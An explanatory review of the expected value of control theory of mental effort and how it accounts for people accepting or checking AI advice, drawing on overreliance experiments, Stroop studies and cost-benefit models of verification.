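# The expected value of control and engagement with AI advice

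## What it takes to engage with AI advice

The expected value of control is a theory from cognitive neuroscience about how people decide how much mental effort to put into a task. According to the theory, people weigh the payoff they expect from thinking harder, and the chance that thinking will help, against the unpleasantness of the effort. The theory is relevant to the many people who now receive recommendations or answers from an AI system at work (AI advice) and have to choose what to do with them while remaining responsible for the decision.

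*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written patient cases and could consult the usual medical references and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on what such systems can do and how to evaluate their output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians averaged 73.3% on a score of diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for those who had unaltered recommendations.

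A physician in this position can do one of three things. She can adopt the recommendation without checking it, which this report calls "acceptance". She can check it against the evidence or her own reasoning before she decides, perhaps by seeing whether the lab values fit the suggested diagnosis. Or she can solve the case without the advice. Physicians in the trial could choose this last option, and only about 70% of those in either group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

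Accepting the AI's advice takes seconds, while solving the case alone could take all of the twelve and a half minutes that the physicians had, on average, for each one. Checking the advice usually takes less time than solving the case, but it can take nearly as long, because a physician who wants to be sure of a diagnosis may have to go through most of the steps of making one.

### Cognitive control and the feeling of effort

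Checking AI advice is hard, partly because an answer is already on the screen. The Stroop task, which John Ridley Stroop published in English in 1935, is a standard demonstration of the general problem. Participants see colour words in coloured ink and have to name the ink colour. When the word "red" appears in blue ink, the right response is "blue", but literate adults can hardly help reading the word, so "red" comes to mind first. People name the ink more slowly and make more mistakes in such cases than they do with a neutral word.

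Psychologists use the term "cognitive control" for the mental processes that keep thought on a goal when a habitual or easier response competes with it. In the Stroop task, the goal is to name the color a word is printed in, and the competing response is to read the word. For a physician with AI advice, the goal is a correct diagnosis, and the easier response is to accept the AI's diagnosis.

The comparison with the Stroop task is imperfect because AI advice is often right, whereas a Stroop participant knows that the word is a distraction and always does better by resisting it. A physician who spends ten minutes checking a correct recommendation reaches the same decision she would have made by accepting it immediately.

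Exerting control also feels like work. William James proposed in 1880 that the feeling of effort arises when a person tries to resolve an internal conflict, such as whether to get out of bed on a cold morning. Researchers still disagree about why control has a cost. Some think the cost comes from lost opportunities, since attention to one task is unavailable for others, and some suspect a biological cost in the brain systems that exert control.

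David, Vassena and Bijleveld (2024), in *The Unpleasantness of Thinking*, tested a more basic assumption, that mental effort feels bad. Earlier experimenters had mostly inferred this from people's tendency to choose the easier of two tasks. David and colleagues instead pooled 170 studies, with 358 tasks and 4,670 people, in which participants had reported how the work felt. The tasks ranged from surgery and flight simulation to sorting thousands of nearly identical items on a computer. In every study, participants filled in a short questionnaire after the task, the NASA Task Load Index. They rated how hard they had to work and, separately, how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they felt.

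When effort and negative feeling were both measured on a 100-point scale, each additional point of effort was associated with 0.85 points more negative feeling (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.96). David and colleagues then looked at 15 features of the tasks and the people that might weaken the link, including feedback, freedom to decide how to do the task, education and work experience. Only the region where a study took place made a significant difference. The link was weaker in studies from Asia than in those from Europe and North America, but still clear.

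That is a strong association, but there are a few reasons to be careful with it. The data are group averages. Groups that found their task more effortful also found it more unpleasant, which doesn't establish that the same holds for one person from one hour to the next. Nobody manipulated effort either, so some people may have felt irritated first and concluded from their irritation that the task must have been hard. And most participants received the same pay however demanding their task was, so part of the bad feeling could be resentment at a poor return on effort. David and colleagues say they cannot rule this out. (It would hardly embarrass a theory in which people weigh effort against reward.)

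The work was not miserable either, with negative feeling averaging 34.6 out of 100, well below the midpoint. David and colleagues suggest that the millions of people who play chess enjoy it despite the effort because the rewards of the game outweigh it. On that reading, people would rather avoid mental effort but will make it when they get enough in return.

### Following advice is not the same as thinking about it

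Overreliance means following incorrect AI advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Experimenters usually measure overreliance as the share of wrong recommendations that participants accept. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that overreliance is a behavior rather than an attitude. Trust makes people more inclined to rely on a system, but so does wanting to save time.

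Both definitions depend on outcomes, so even the best policy can lead to overreliance. Suppose a system is right in 95 cases out of 100, and a person working alone is right in 80 but can't tell which cases the system gets wrong. Her best policy is to follow it every time, but she will then overrely on it in five cases out of 100. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, raise a related objection to the usual definition. In their view, it fails to separate misjudging how likely the AI is to be right from choosing badly given that judgment.

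Neither term covers whether the person thought, which is a more awkward problem for the study of mental effort. A participant may accept a wrong recommendation at a glance, or after reading the explanation carefully and finding it plausible. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises the second possibility, after experiments in which engagement seemed to help learning but did not clearly explain overreliance.

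Correct advice reveals even less about how the physician engaged with it. If she and the system both arrive at pneumonia, the chart reads "pneumonia" whether she worked it out herself, checked the system's reasoning or accepted its answer without checking. Guo and colleagues therefore define a person's level of reliance as the probability that she goes with the AI when her own answer differs from the AI's.

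To learn a participant's own answer, an experimenter has to ask for it before showing the advice, and then ask again afterwards. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this two-step procedure in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. The procedure shows who changed their mind and in which direction, but it also changes the behavior being studied. Participants who have already worked through a case can't use the advice to avoid that work, and avoiding it is what makes accepting advice attractive.

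### Measures that come closer

Time is the easiest thing to record. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists spent an average of 21 seconds on a mammography exam without AI and 13 seconds with it. The times alone don't show whether they cut wasted or necessary effort, and the accuracy results are mixed, since with AI the radiologists missed somewhat more cancers but raised fewer false alarms.

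Time on screen is also an imprecise measure of attention. *TraceMind* (2026), a study of people producing content with a language model, sorted pieces of content by how long each was visible and by how actively the person engaged with it. The two measures differed in 27.8% of cases. When content was visible only briefly, people took in more of it if they had engaged with it actively.

Decision times hint at when people engage with AI advice. Participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) decided faster when the AI agreed with their first choice. They also missed an attention test in one of the explanations, though the researchers admit they hid the test too well. The AI had agreed with every participant's first choice on that item, and the researchers wonder whether people read explanations closely only when they hope to learn something new.

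Recording what people open tells us more about their engagement than measuring how long they take. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, had 917 people answer questions about short news and history videos. Some could only watch the videos, and others could also ask an AI assistant with access to the videos. For one group, the assistant answered correctly in the first two rounds and gave plausible but false answers in the third. The software logged whether each person had watched most of the segment that contained the answer.

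Among people who had not watched the video, the assistant's false answers cut accuracy by 29 to 32 percentage points compared with people who had no assistant. Among those who had watched it, the loss was 5 to 9 points. Participants chose whether to watch, and those who did may have been more careful in general, so the gap does not measure the effect of watching alone. Confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 throughout, so asking people how sure they were would not have revealed the loss in accuracy. Some people did respond to the false answers. With short videos, participants asked the assistant and then went to the video in 15.7% of cases when the assistant was deceiving, compared with 7.9% when it was honest.

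Planted errors, which Møller and colleagues also used, avoid the problem of agreement. When the experimenter knows that the advice is wrong, a participant who follows it has either not checked or checked and missed the error. To tell which, the experimenter also needs a record of checking on the same case. Many participants do follow wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which many of the 27 radiologists did so.

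Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, collected both. Fifty-six medical students and physicians judged whether each of 24 chest X-rays showed pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung. The AI recommendation was wrong on only six of them, because more frequent errors might have led participants to distrust the advice from the start. Han and colleagues logged whether the participant zoomed in on the X-ray or inspected part of it up close. Half of the participants could also open a card with hints on where to look. The results below are for the other half, who had no card, on the cases with wrong advice. The figures for "checked, then followed" and "rejected without a check" come from subtraction, given that participants rejected 51.2% of the wrong recommendations.

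| Response to wrong advice | Logged check | No logged check |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it | 11.3% | 37.5% |
| Rejected it | 17.3% | 33.9% |

The 37.5% is about as close as the experiment gets to observing acceptance directly. However, the log could miss checks. In 33.9% of these cases, people rejected wrong advice without any recorded check. Some may have guessed, but others had probably looked at the X-ray without zooming in, which the log did not record.

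Eye tracking fills part of that gap. On cases with wrong advice, participants without the card moved their gaze between the recommendation and the X-ray about six times, and participants in general did so more often when the advice was wrong. So they seem to have noticed a problem in at least some of these cases. Han and colleagues caution that gaze does not prove comprehension, and that frequent switching can also come from uncertainty or a demanding interface.

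Another way to measure engagement is to test what people learned, on the assumption that people learn little from material they have barely processed. In the first experiment of *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), people who received an AI recommendation with an informative explanation did better at the task than people without AI support, but they learned nothing from the explanations. Apparently, they had not thought much about them.

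### Can acceptance be predicted?

The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of instruction in evaluating AI output, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. Laziness, gullibility or inadequate training is therefore a poor explanation for why they followed bad advice.

The expected value of control offers a different explanation, in which people check less when little depends on being right, when they doubt that checking would improve their decision, and when checking takes a lot of effort. If so, acceptance depends on payoff, efficacy (how much a person's effort changes the chance of a good outcome) and the effort checking takes, and an experimenter who changes one of these and holds the others constant should be able to predict whether people will check more or less. If people accept advice out of habit, or because they could not spot the error however hard they tried, paying them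 more for a correct answer should change very little.

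## How expected payoff, efficacy and effort cost set mental effort

The theory behind these predictions began as an explanation of a part of the brain. The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner side of the frontal lobes, becomes active in response to pain, mistakes, rewards and difficult tasks, and by 2013 researchers had proposed a long list of functions for it. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, argued that a single function lay behind the list. They proposed that the region estimates the expected value of control and uses the result to set how much control a person applies. Researchers still dispute this claim about the region, but the theory's predictions about behavior come from the estimate, which can be defined without mentioning the brain.

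### The equation

Shenhav and colleagues treat control as a signal that adjusts more basic mental processes. They illustrate this with an older computer model of the Stroop task, a small neural network with strong connections from a written word to saying it and weaker ones from a color to naming it. By default, the network reads the word. Another unit, which represents the goal of naming the color, strengthens the color pathway when active. If it is active enough, the network names the color instead.

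A control signal therefore has an identity, which is the task it supports, and an intensity, which is how strongly it supports that task. Its expected value is:

EVC(signal, state) = Σ Pr(outcome | signal, state) × Value(outcome) − Cost(signal)

The state is the current situation, including facts about the person such as her motivation. The outcomes are the possible results, such as a correct answer or an error. The expected payoff is the sum of the outcomes' values to the person, each multiplied by the outcome's probability given this signal in this state. The last term is the cost of the effort, which depends only on the signal and grows with its intensity.

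Value can include more than the immediate reward. Shenhav and colleagues define it as:

Value(outcome) = immediate reward + γ × (the highest EVC available after that outcome)

Here γ is a number between zero and one that sets how much the future counts. A student who works through a dull chapter gets no reward that evening, but she ends up in a state where effort on the exam is worth more.

According to the theory, people choose the signal with the highest EVC, which determines both which task they pursue and how hard they work at it. For example, a person could name the color with mild attention, name it with full concentration, or simply read the word. Reading the word has the highest EVC when nothing depends on the color.

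In the expected value of control equation, efficacy is the amount by which more intense control raises the probability of a good outcome. It is included in the outcome probabilities and has no separate term.

### How the best intensity changes with difficulty

In this invented example, a task has two possible answers, so a person who makes no effort is right half the time. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one earns nothing. She can work at five levels of intensity, and the effort cost rises faster than the intensity. Each cell gives her chance of being right, followed by the EVC in points.

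| Intensity | Cost | Easy task | Hard task | Nearly impossible task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50%, 5.0 | 50%, 5.0 | 50%, 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 80%, 7.5 | 60%, 5.5 | 52%, 4.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 92%, 7.2 | 80%, 6.0 | 56%, 3.6 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 96%, 5.1 | 92%, 4.7 | 62%, 1.7 |
| 4 | 8 | 98%, 1.8 | 96%, 1.6 | 70%, −1.0 |

On the easy task, her best choice is level 1. She would be right more often at level 2, but this would add only 1.2 points to her expected payoff, less than the additional effort cost of 1.5. On the hard task, level 1 achieves little, so her best choice is level 2. On the nearly impossible task, she should not try at all, because even the greatest effort adds only 2 points to her expected payoff and has an effort cost of 8.

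So effort rises with difficulty up to a point, then falls sharply when effort stops helping, even if the person still cares a great deal about the result. If a correct answer earns 20 points instead of 10, the best effort level rises from 1 to 2 on the easy task but stays at zero on the nearly impossible one.

The general rule is to keep raising the intensity for as long as the next step adds more payoff than cost. At the best intensity, the two are equal:

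(increase in the chance of success per unit of control) × (value of success) = (increase in cost per unit of control)

Under this rule, a reward that arrives regardless of effort does not affect how much effort a person chooses, however large the reward is. The rule also multiplies efficacy by the value of success, so a bigger reward should do little to increase effort when effort hardly changes the result.

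Physiological studies fit this pattern. Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026), in *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*, describe studies that measure effort by the response of the heart and blood vessels. The response is greatest when a task is hard but still possible and success matters enough to justify the work. Otto and colleagues also warn against equating difficulty with effort. A badly blurred picture is difficult to recognise but not necessarily effortful to look at.

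### Monitoring, specification and regulation

Shenhav and colleagues divide control into three functions. Specification is the choice of a signal, as in the table above. Regulation carries out that choice by strengthening attention to the color or holding back a hasty response. Monitoring supplies the information needed for the choice and prompts a new one when circumstances change. Shenhav and colleagues assign monitoring and specification to the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and regulation mainly to the lateral prefrontal cortex.

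A person seldom knows in advance how much control a task needs, so she has to monitor for signs such as errors, delays and negative feedback. Conflict between possible answers is one of the earliest signs. If "red" and "blue" both come to mind, she is probably not concentrating hard enough, and she can notice this before she makes a mistake.

These signs have to be indirect. Ritz, Frömer and Shenhav (2026), in *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice*, point out that a person who already knew which option was better would have no need to control her decision. Similarly, a physician can't decide to check only the AI's wrong recommendations, because she checks to find out which ones are wrong.

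### An experiment on reward and efficacy

Many experiments have found that people do better on tests of control when good performance pays more. Efficacy is harder to study because the obvious way to reduce it, making the task more difficult, also reduces the expected reward. Frömer, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*, found a way to vary the two separately.

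Their participants did the Stroop task. Before each word, a picture showed whether the trial was worth $0.10 or $1.00 and whether performance would determine the reward. When it did, a fast and accurate response always earned the money. When it did not, the computer gave rewards at random, as often as the participant had recently earned them on the other trials. The two kinds of trial were equally hard and paid equally often, so they differed only in whether performance affected the reward.

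In the first experiment, with 21 people, correct responses were about 10 milliseconds faster for the larger reward and 15 milliseconds faster when the reward depended on performance. In the second, with 44 people, the differences were 5 and 6 milliseconds. A third experiment, with 35 people, used four levels of reward between $0.10 and $0.80 and four levels of efficacy between 25% and 100%, and responses again became faster as either rose. Accuracy did not fall in any of the experiments, so people did not speed up just by being less careful.

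These effects are small. Correct responses in the second experiment took about 650 milliseconds on average, and each effect was less than 1% of that. The experiments are better evidence that efficacy affects effort than that the effect is large, at least when people are already working against a deadline of a fraction of a second.

The theory also predicts that reward and efficacy multiply each other's effects, so a larger reward speeds people up more when performance counts. Frömer and colleagues found this interaction in the second and third experiments. In the first, it was about the same size as in the second but not statistically significant (p = 0.116). They suggest that 21 people were too few to detect it.

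The simple version of the theory predicts that people should put in no effort when performance doesn't affect the reward, but they still tried reasonably hard. Frömer and colleagues offer several explanations. People may dislike making errors even when errors don't reduce their reward. Relaxing on one trial and concentrating again on the next may also take effort, since the two kinds of trial were mixed together. Or people may have a lifelong expectation that effort is rewarded, which a picture on a screen doesn't fully override.

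### What happened in the brain and the pupils

In the second experiment, Frömer and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) and looked at two signals between the picture and the word. The first, the P3b, peaks about a quarter to half a second after a cue, and researchers usually link it to evaluating the cue's meaning. The second, the contingent negative variation, builds up in the last half-second before the word and seems to reflect preparation.

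Both signals were larger when the reward was higher and when performance counted. Only the second signal was more sensitive to reward when efficacy was high, and the statistical evidence for this was weak (p = 0.046). Frömer and colleagues conclude that people first evaluate reward and efficacy separately, then combine them to decide how much control to apply. In support of this, the second signal also better predicted how fast a person would respond on that trial.

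Pupils widen with arousal and often with mental effort, so Frömer and colleagues expected them to be larger when reward and efficacy were high. Reward made no difference, and pupils were smaller when efficacy was high, meaning that rewards depended on performance. Frömer and colleagues suggest that random rewards made people uncertain, which increased their arousal. They also argue that general arousal cannot explain the faster responses, since pupil size indicates more arousal on the trials where people were slower. The argument is reasonable, but they proposed the uncertainty explanation after seeing the data.

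Other pupil studies have also had mixed results. According to *Reward and Efficacy Modulate the Rate of Anticipatory Pupil Dilation*, people's pupils widen in anticipation of a rewarded trial in simple tasks, such as reacting to a signal, but studies with more complex tasks have found little or no such effect. Pupil size before a task is therefore a doubtful measure of how much effort someone is about to make.

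### Choosing to make an effort

These experiments measured how hard people tried at the Stroop task, which everyone had to do. Someone who receives AI advice can skip the work altogether. In *Motivation to exert effort dynamically adapts to reward context and environmental controllability*, Li, Vriens and colleagues (2026) point out this difference between performing a task and choosing to take it on.

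Li and colleagues gave 61 students a series of offers. A student could accept a calculation such as 4 + 7 + 9 for 40 or 50 points, or turn it down and do a trivial one for a chance at 30. In some blocks a correct answer to an accepted calculation earned the points 80% of the time, and in others only 20% of the time. The students had to discover these odds for themselves. Bonus points kept the average income the same in both kinds of block. They conclude that the motivation to make an effort adapts to how much control people have over their rewards, and also to how plentiful rewards are in general.

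### Rewards for success and penalties for errors

The payoff in the equation combines the gain from a correct response with the loss from an error. Leng, Yee and colleagues (2021) varied the two separately in *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control*. They gave 32 people a series of 8-to-12-second intervals and let them complete as many Stroop trials as they liked in each. Each correct response earned 1 or 10 cents, and each error cost 1 or 10 cents.

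People responded faster and were just as accurate when rewards were larger, but they slowed down and made fewer errors when penalties were larger. A second experiment with 65 people and an intermediate level of 5 cents found the same pattern.

Leng and colleagues explain this with the drift diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions. The model treats a decision as a gradual accumulation of noisy evidence that ends when the evidence reaches a threshold. People can perform better by focusing harder, so that evidence accumulates faster, or by raising the threshold, so that they need more evidence before they respond. Focusing makes responses both faster and more accurate. A higher threshold makes them more accurate but slower. Leng and colleagues assume that people choose the combination that maximises:

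(R × share correct − P × share wrong) / time per response − E × v²

R is the value of a correct response, P is the unpleasantness of an error, v is the speed at which evidence accumulates, and E is the weight of the effort cost. Without an effort cost, everyone would always do best to focus as hard as possible, so a larger reward could not improve their focus. Larger rewards did improve focus, which is some evidence that focusing has an effort cost.

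The formula predicts that people respond to higher rewards mainly by focusing harder and to higher penalties mainly by raising the threshold. The estimates from both experiments agreed with this prediction. They also implied that people in the first experiment gave more weight to losing money than to gaining the same amount.

People can therefore work harder while appearing to work less. Under the larger penalty, they got fewer answers right per second, so an observer who judged them by output would have thought they were slacking. "Raising the stakes" is also an imprecise description, because a bonus for correct decisions and a penalty for mistakes may change behavior in different ways.

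### Believing that effort helps

The probabilities in the equation have to be the person's own estimates, since she has nothing else to go on. Stolicyn, Romaniuk and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Link Between Motivational Factors and Cognitive Deficits in Depression*, build this into the theory by adding a term for how much control people believe they have. They wanted to know whether motivation could explain why people with depression do worse on tests of memory and attention. In their model, the value of an amount of effort f is:

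U(f) = V₁ × P(f, α) + V₂ × (1 − P(f, α)) − η × f

V₁ is the value of a correct answer, V₂ is the value of an error, and η is the cost of a unit of effort. P is the person's estimate of her chance of being right, which depends on how much effort she makes and on α, how much she believes effort affects the result. When α is low, she expects extra effort to improve her chances only slightly, even if it would in fact improve them a lot.

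Stolicyn and colleagues applied the model to a memory test in which people see an abstract pattern and must pick it out from similar ones a few seconds later. Effort here is the number of features a person memorises, up to eight. They simulated 200 participants, each doing 1,000 trials, and set the model so that healthy participants were right about 90% of the time. When they cut participants' belief in control by 40%, accuracy fell to 79%. The simulated participants' memories were intact, but they memorised fewer features because they expected less benefit from each one.

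The belief also affected how the simulated participants responded to mistakes. After an error, they concluded that the test was harder than they had thought and memorised more features on the next trial, consistent with the table above for a moderately hard task. This improved accuracy by 4.7 percentage points in the healthy version and by only 1.4 points in the version with a weak belief in control.

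These simulations, which include no new data from people, show that doubt about one's own influence would be enough to produce poor performance, but not that it is the usual cause in depression. Stolicyn and colleagues mention other possibilities, including a higher cost of effort and distraction by unhappy thoughts. The explanations would be hard to tell apart, because accuracy also fell to 79% when they cut the value of a correct answer by 79% and left the belief in control unchanged.

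### The dispute over the anterior cingulate cortex

Some of the best evidence for the role of the anterior cingulate comes from patients awaiting an operation that destroys part of it. Shenhav and colleagues describe a study in which surgeons recorded from single neurons in the region while these patients did a Stroop-like task. The neurons fired more when responses conflicted. Before the operation, the patients responded faster to a conflicting trial if the previous trial had also involved conflict, as if they were still concentrating. This advantage disappeared after the operation.

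Critics think the region has a different function. In *The surprising role of anterior cingulate in motivated control*, Alexander and Vassena describe a brain-imaging experiment that compared the theory with a rival theory that the region registers surprise. Participants had to choose quickly between options worth different amounts of money. As Alexander and Vassena interpret it, the expected value of control predicts little activity when the choice is easy, because no control is needed, and little when the options are nearly equal, because control would gain nothing. The rival theory predicts high activity in both cases. The scans matched the rival theory's predictions, and no brain region showed the pattern predicted by their version of the expected value of control.

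Ritz and colleagues, who include one of the theory's originators, have reanalysed the behavior of the 22 participants. In the critics' version of the theory, people lower their threshold on hard choices to answer before the deadline, and the original analysis seemed to confirm this. But that analysis treated the threshold as constant within each choice. Ritz and colleagues let it fall as the 0.75-second deadline approached, which fitted the response times much better. The threshold then appeared, if anything, slightly higher on hard choices. They also found that a model that does not adjust control to the value of the options could reproduce the behavior.

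This weakens the case against the theory but does little to support it. If people weren't using the kind of control the critics had in mind, the scans could not show whether the region calculates the value of that control. Ritz and colleagues did not reanalyse the scans, and they had few participants. They add that activity related to surprise is compatible with the expected value of control, because a monitor should detect surprise, among other things. They may be right, but this also makes the theory harder to refute with brain scans.

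The equation gives the same predictions about when people will make an effort whether the calculation happens in the anterior cingulate, somewhere else or in several places at once.

### The dispute over where the cost comes from

The theory assumes that control is costly without explaining why, and Otto and colleagues find no consensus on the reason. They compare three kinds of explanation using the N-back task, in which people watch a stream of letters and say whether each matches the one N letters earlier. People find the task more effortful as N rises. They will give up money to avoid the hardest versions, and some choose physical pain over doing them.

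On the lost-opportunity account, mental effort is costly because the brain has to reserve shared resources for one task at a time. On a second account, the cost depends on how much information a person has to process to get from their initial beliefs to their final ones. A third account attributes the cost to the energy the brain needs to reach and maintain the unstable patterns of activity that demanding tasks require.

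All three explanations of why effort is costly can account for why remembering more letters feels worse, although the first needs some extra assumptions. An experimenter who only changes the reward or the efficacy of effort can therefore ignore the dispute. The dispute matters more when the cost itself changes. If effort is costly because it displaces other activities, the same work should feel worse to someone with something better to do. The other two explanations don't obviously predict that.

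### Inferring the cost from behavior

A more serious problem is that nobody can observe the effort cost directly. If a person won't concentrate for a dollar, a defender of the theory can always say that the effort outweighed the dollar for her. If defenders can assume any effort cost they like, the equation could fit almost any single decision.

*Estimating the costs of cognitive control from task performance* (Musslick, Cohen and Shenhav, 2018) tests a way to estimate a person's control costs from their behavior. The method relies on the rule that, at the best intensity of control, a little more would add as much cost as payoff. An experimenter varies the reward for a task, records how accuracy changes, and infers the cost that would make this behavior optimal. In tests on simulated people whose true costs were known, the method recovered those costs almost perfectly.

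But it did so only because Musslick and colleagues also knew how well each simulated person could do the task without control, how much she cared about money, and how much she cared about being right for its own sake. When they wrongly assumed that these were the same for everyone, the estimates could be badly wrong, and sometimes the person with the lower effort cost appeared to have the higher one. A researcher who compares two real people faces this problem every time, since the one who tries less may find effort more unpleasant or may just care less about the money.

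The theory is easier to test when it predicts changes in one person's behavior. If the task stays the same, her effort cost should stay roughly the same. Paying her more for success, or making success depend more on her performance, should then lead her to apply more control. Frömer and colleagues could test this without knowing any participant's effort cost.

Of the three disputes, this one is the most relevant to AI advice, because a single decision to accept a recommendation does not show which of the theory's inputs led to it.

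## A cost-benefit model of accepting or checking AI advice

A single case may not show why a person accepted the AI's advice, but a model can predict how often people will accept advice if the stakes, the AI or the effort of checking changes. The simplest models leave out checking, so a person can only accept the recommendation or solve the case herself.

### Accepting the advice or solving the case alone

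*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) proposed a model of the choice between accepting and checking AI advice, and *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) used it to explain overreliance. The person receives a reward γ for a correct final decision and a penalty β for a wrong one. Solving the case herself also takes effort, which subtracts λ from her payoff whether or not she gets it right.

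| | Right decision | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | γ | −β |
| Solve alone | γ − λ | −β − λ |

P_AI is the chance that the AI is right, and P_H is the chance that she would be right on her own. Accepting is worth P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β on average, which simplifies to P_AI × (γ + β) − β. Solving the case is worth P_H × (γ + β) − β − λ. She does best to accept when the first is at least as large as the second:

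P_AI × (γ + β) − β ≥ P_H × (γ + β) − β − λ

Adding β to both sides and dividing by γ + β gives the rule:

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

The stakes, γ + β, are the difference in value to her between a right and a wrong decision. Suppose a radiologist is right 90% of the time and the AI 85%. A right decision earns her 10 points, a wrong one loses her 10, and reading the scan herself takes 2 points of effort. Her threshold is 90% − 2/20, or 80%. The AI's accuracy is above that, so she should accept its answer. Accepting is worth 7 points on average, while reading the scan is worth 8 points minus 2 for effort, or 6.

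She may know that she diagnoses better than the AI. Her own reading would raise the chance of a right decision by five percentage points. With stakes of 20 points, that is worth 1 point to her, but the effort would take away 2. This is a simple form of the expected value of control, which compares efficacy multiplied by stakes with the effort required. Telling her more about the AI's accuracy would not change her decision to accept its advice, because she already knows how accurate it is.

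The gap between her accuracy and her threshold, λ / (γ + β), can be large. In Bansal and colleagues' main example, the person is never wrong, a right decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point, and solving the case deducts half a point. She should still accept any recommendation with at least a 75% chance of being right. The gap shrinks as the stakes rise or the effort falls, and it disappears only when solving the case takes no effort.

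Holstein and colleagues, who also tested a bonus for independent work, expect the gap to be widest in medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation. Diagnosis counts as a low-stakes job here because γ and β are the physician's own gains and losses, and a salary she receives whether or not she is right adds to neither.

The rule makes three strong assumptions: the person always picks the better option, the AI's stated confidence is accurate, and, in the original version, she is equally good at every case. The last is easy to relax by applying the rule to one case at a time. Estimating λ and P_H is harder because, as Holstein and colleagues acknowledge, both are difficult to observe and vary between people and tasks. Musslick and colleagues had the same problem with inferring effort costs from performance.

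### Checking as a third option

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) points out that how much work checking saves, compared with doing the task oneself, depends on what the AI shows with its answer. If the AI names a scientist's birthplace and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives it, the reader can confirm the answer in seconds. If it calls a film review positive and highlights the words that most influenced that judgment, the reader learns something about the AI but still has to read the review to check the answer.

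Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, gives a value to each of the three options. An answer can be right, partly right or wrong, with scores of 1, ½ and 0:

Solve = p_self − c_solve

Accept = P(right) + ½ × P(partly right) − c_accept

Check = P(right) + ½ × (1 + m) × P(partly right) + e × p_self × P(wrong) − c_accept − c_check

Here p_self is the person's chance of success alone, e is her chance of noticing a wrong answer, and m is her chance of turning a partly right answer into a right one. The probabilities that the AI's answer is right, partly right or wrong are her beliefs. When she notices a wrong answer, she has to solve the case herself, so she succeeds with probability p_self. The cost of checking, c_check, includes that extra work.

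Subtracting the second value from the third shows when checking is better than accepting:

Check − Accept = ½ × m × P(partly right) + e × p_self × P(wrong) − c_check

Suppose she believes the AI is right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%. If m is 0.5, e is 0.6 and p_self is 0.7 (again, invented values), checking raises her expected score by 0.067, so checking is worthwhile only if its effort cost is less than about 7% of the value of a right answer. Biswas's default cost for a medium-difficulty task is 10%, so she should accept the advice without checking.

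Biswas doesn't assume that people always choose the best option. The probability of each is proportional to exp(θ × value), where θ is usually 10 and a higher θ means fewer mistakes. In this example, accepting is better by 0.033, so she would accept about 1.4 times as often as she checked. If it were better by 0.3, she would accept about 20 times as often. (In the full model, people also learn about the AI from experience and from one another.)

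In these equations, a harder task makes the AI wrong more often, which is a reason to check, but it also makes errors harder to notice and checking more laborious. In Biswas's simulations, the last two effects outweighed the first, and overreliance rose from about 0.02 on the easiest tasks to 0.38 on the hardest ones with a poor AI. An experimenter who makes a task harder and sees less checking therefore can't tell whether people found checking too laborious or doubted that it would help.

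Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task herself, give it to an AI and accept the result unchecked, or give it to an AI and check the result. They show that a tiny difference in her ability to catch errors can change which option is best for her. Two similar colleagues using the same AI might therefore work in quite different ways.

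### How much to check

Biswas treats checking as a single act with a fixed cost, but a physician can glance at the lab values or spend ten minutes on the whole chart. The following example uses invented numbers to model the choice of how thoroughly to check.

The stakes are S, and the AI is right with probability p. Checking at intensity k has an effort cost of c × k and catches a share e × (1 − exp(−k)) of the AI's errors, which the person then corrects. The most she could ever catch is e. At an intensity of 1 she catches 63% of what she could catch, and at an intensity of 2 she catches 86%, so each further step achieves less. If a wrong decision is worth zero, the expected value of control is:

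EVC(k) = S × [p + (1 − p) × e × (1 − exp(−k))] − c × k

The part in square brackets is the chance that the final decision is right, either because the AI was right or because the person caught its error. A little more intensity adds payoff at a rate of S × (1 − p) × e × exp(−k) and adds cost at a rate of c. The best intensity is where the two are equal:

k* = ln[S × (1 − p) × e / c]

If this is negative, she should not check at all. The table gives the results for stakes of 100 and c = 2.

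| AI accuracy | Most errors she could catch (e) | Best intensity (k*) | AI errors caught | Wrong final decisions | EVC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 1.61 | 80% | 2% | 94.8 |
| 95% | 100% | 0.92 | 60% | 2% | 96.2 |
| 98% | 100% | 0 | 0% | 2% | 98.0 |
| 99% | 100% | 0 | 0% | 1% | 99.0 |
| 90% | 20% | 0 | 0% | 10% | 90.0 |

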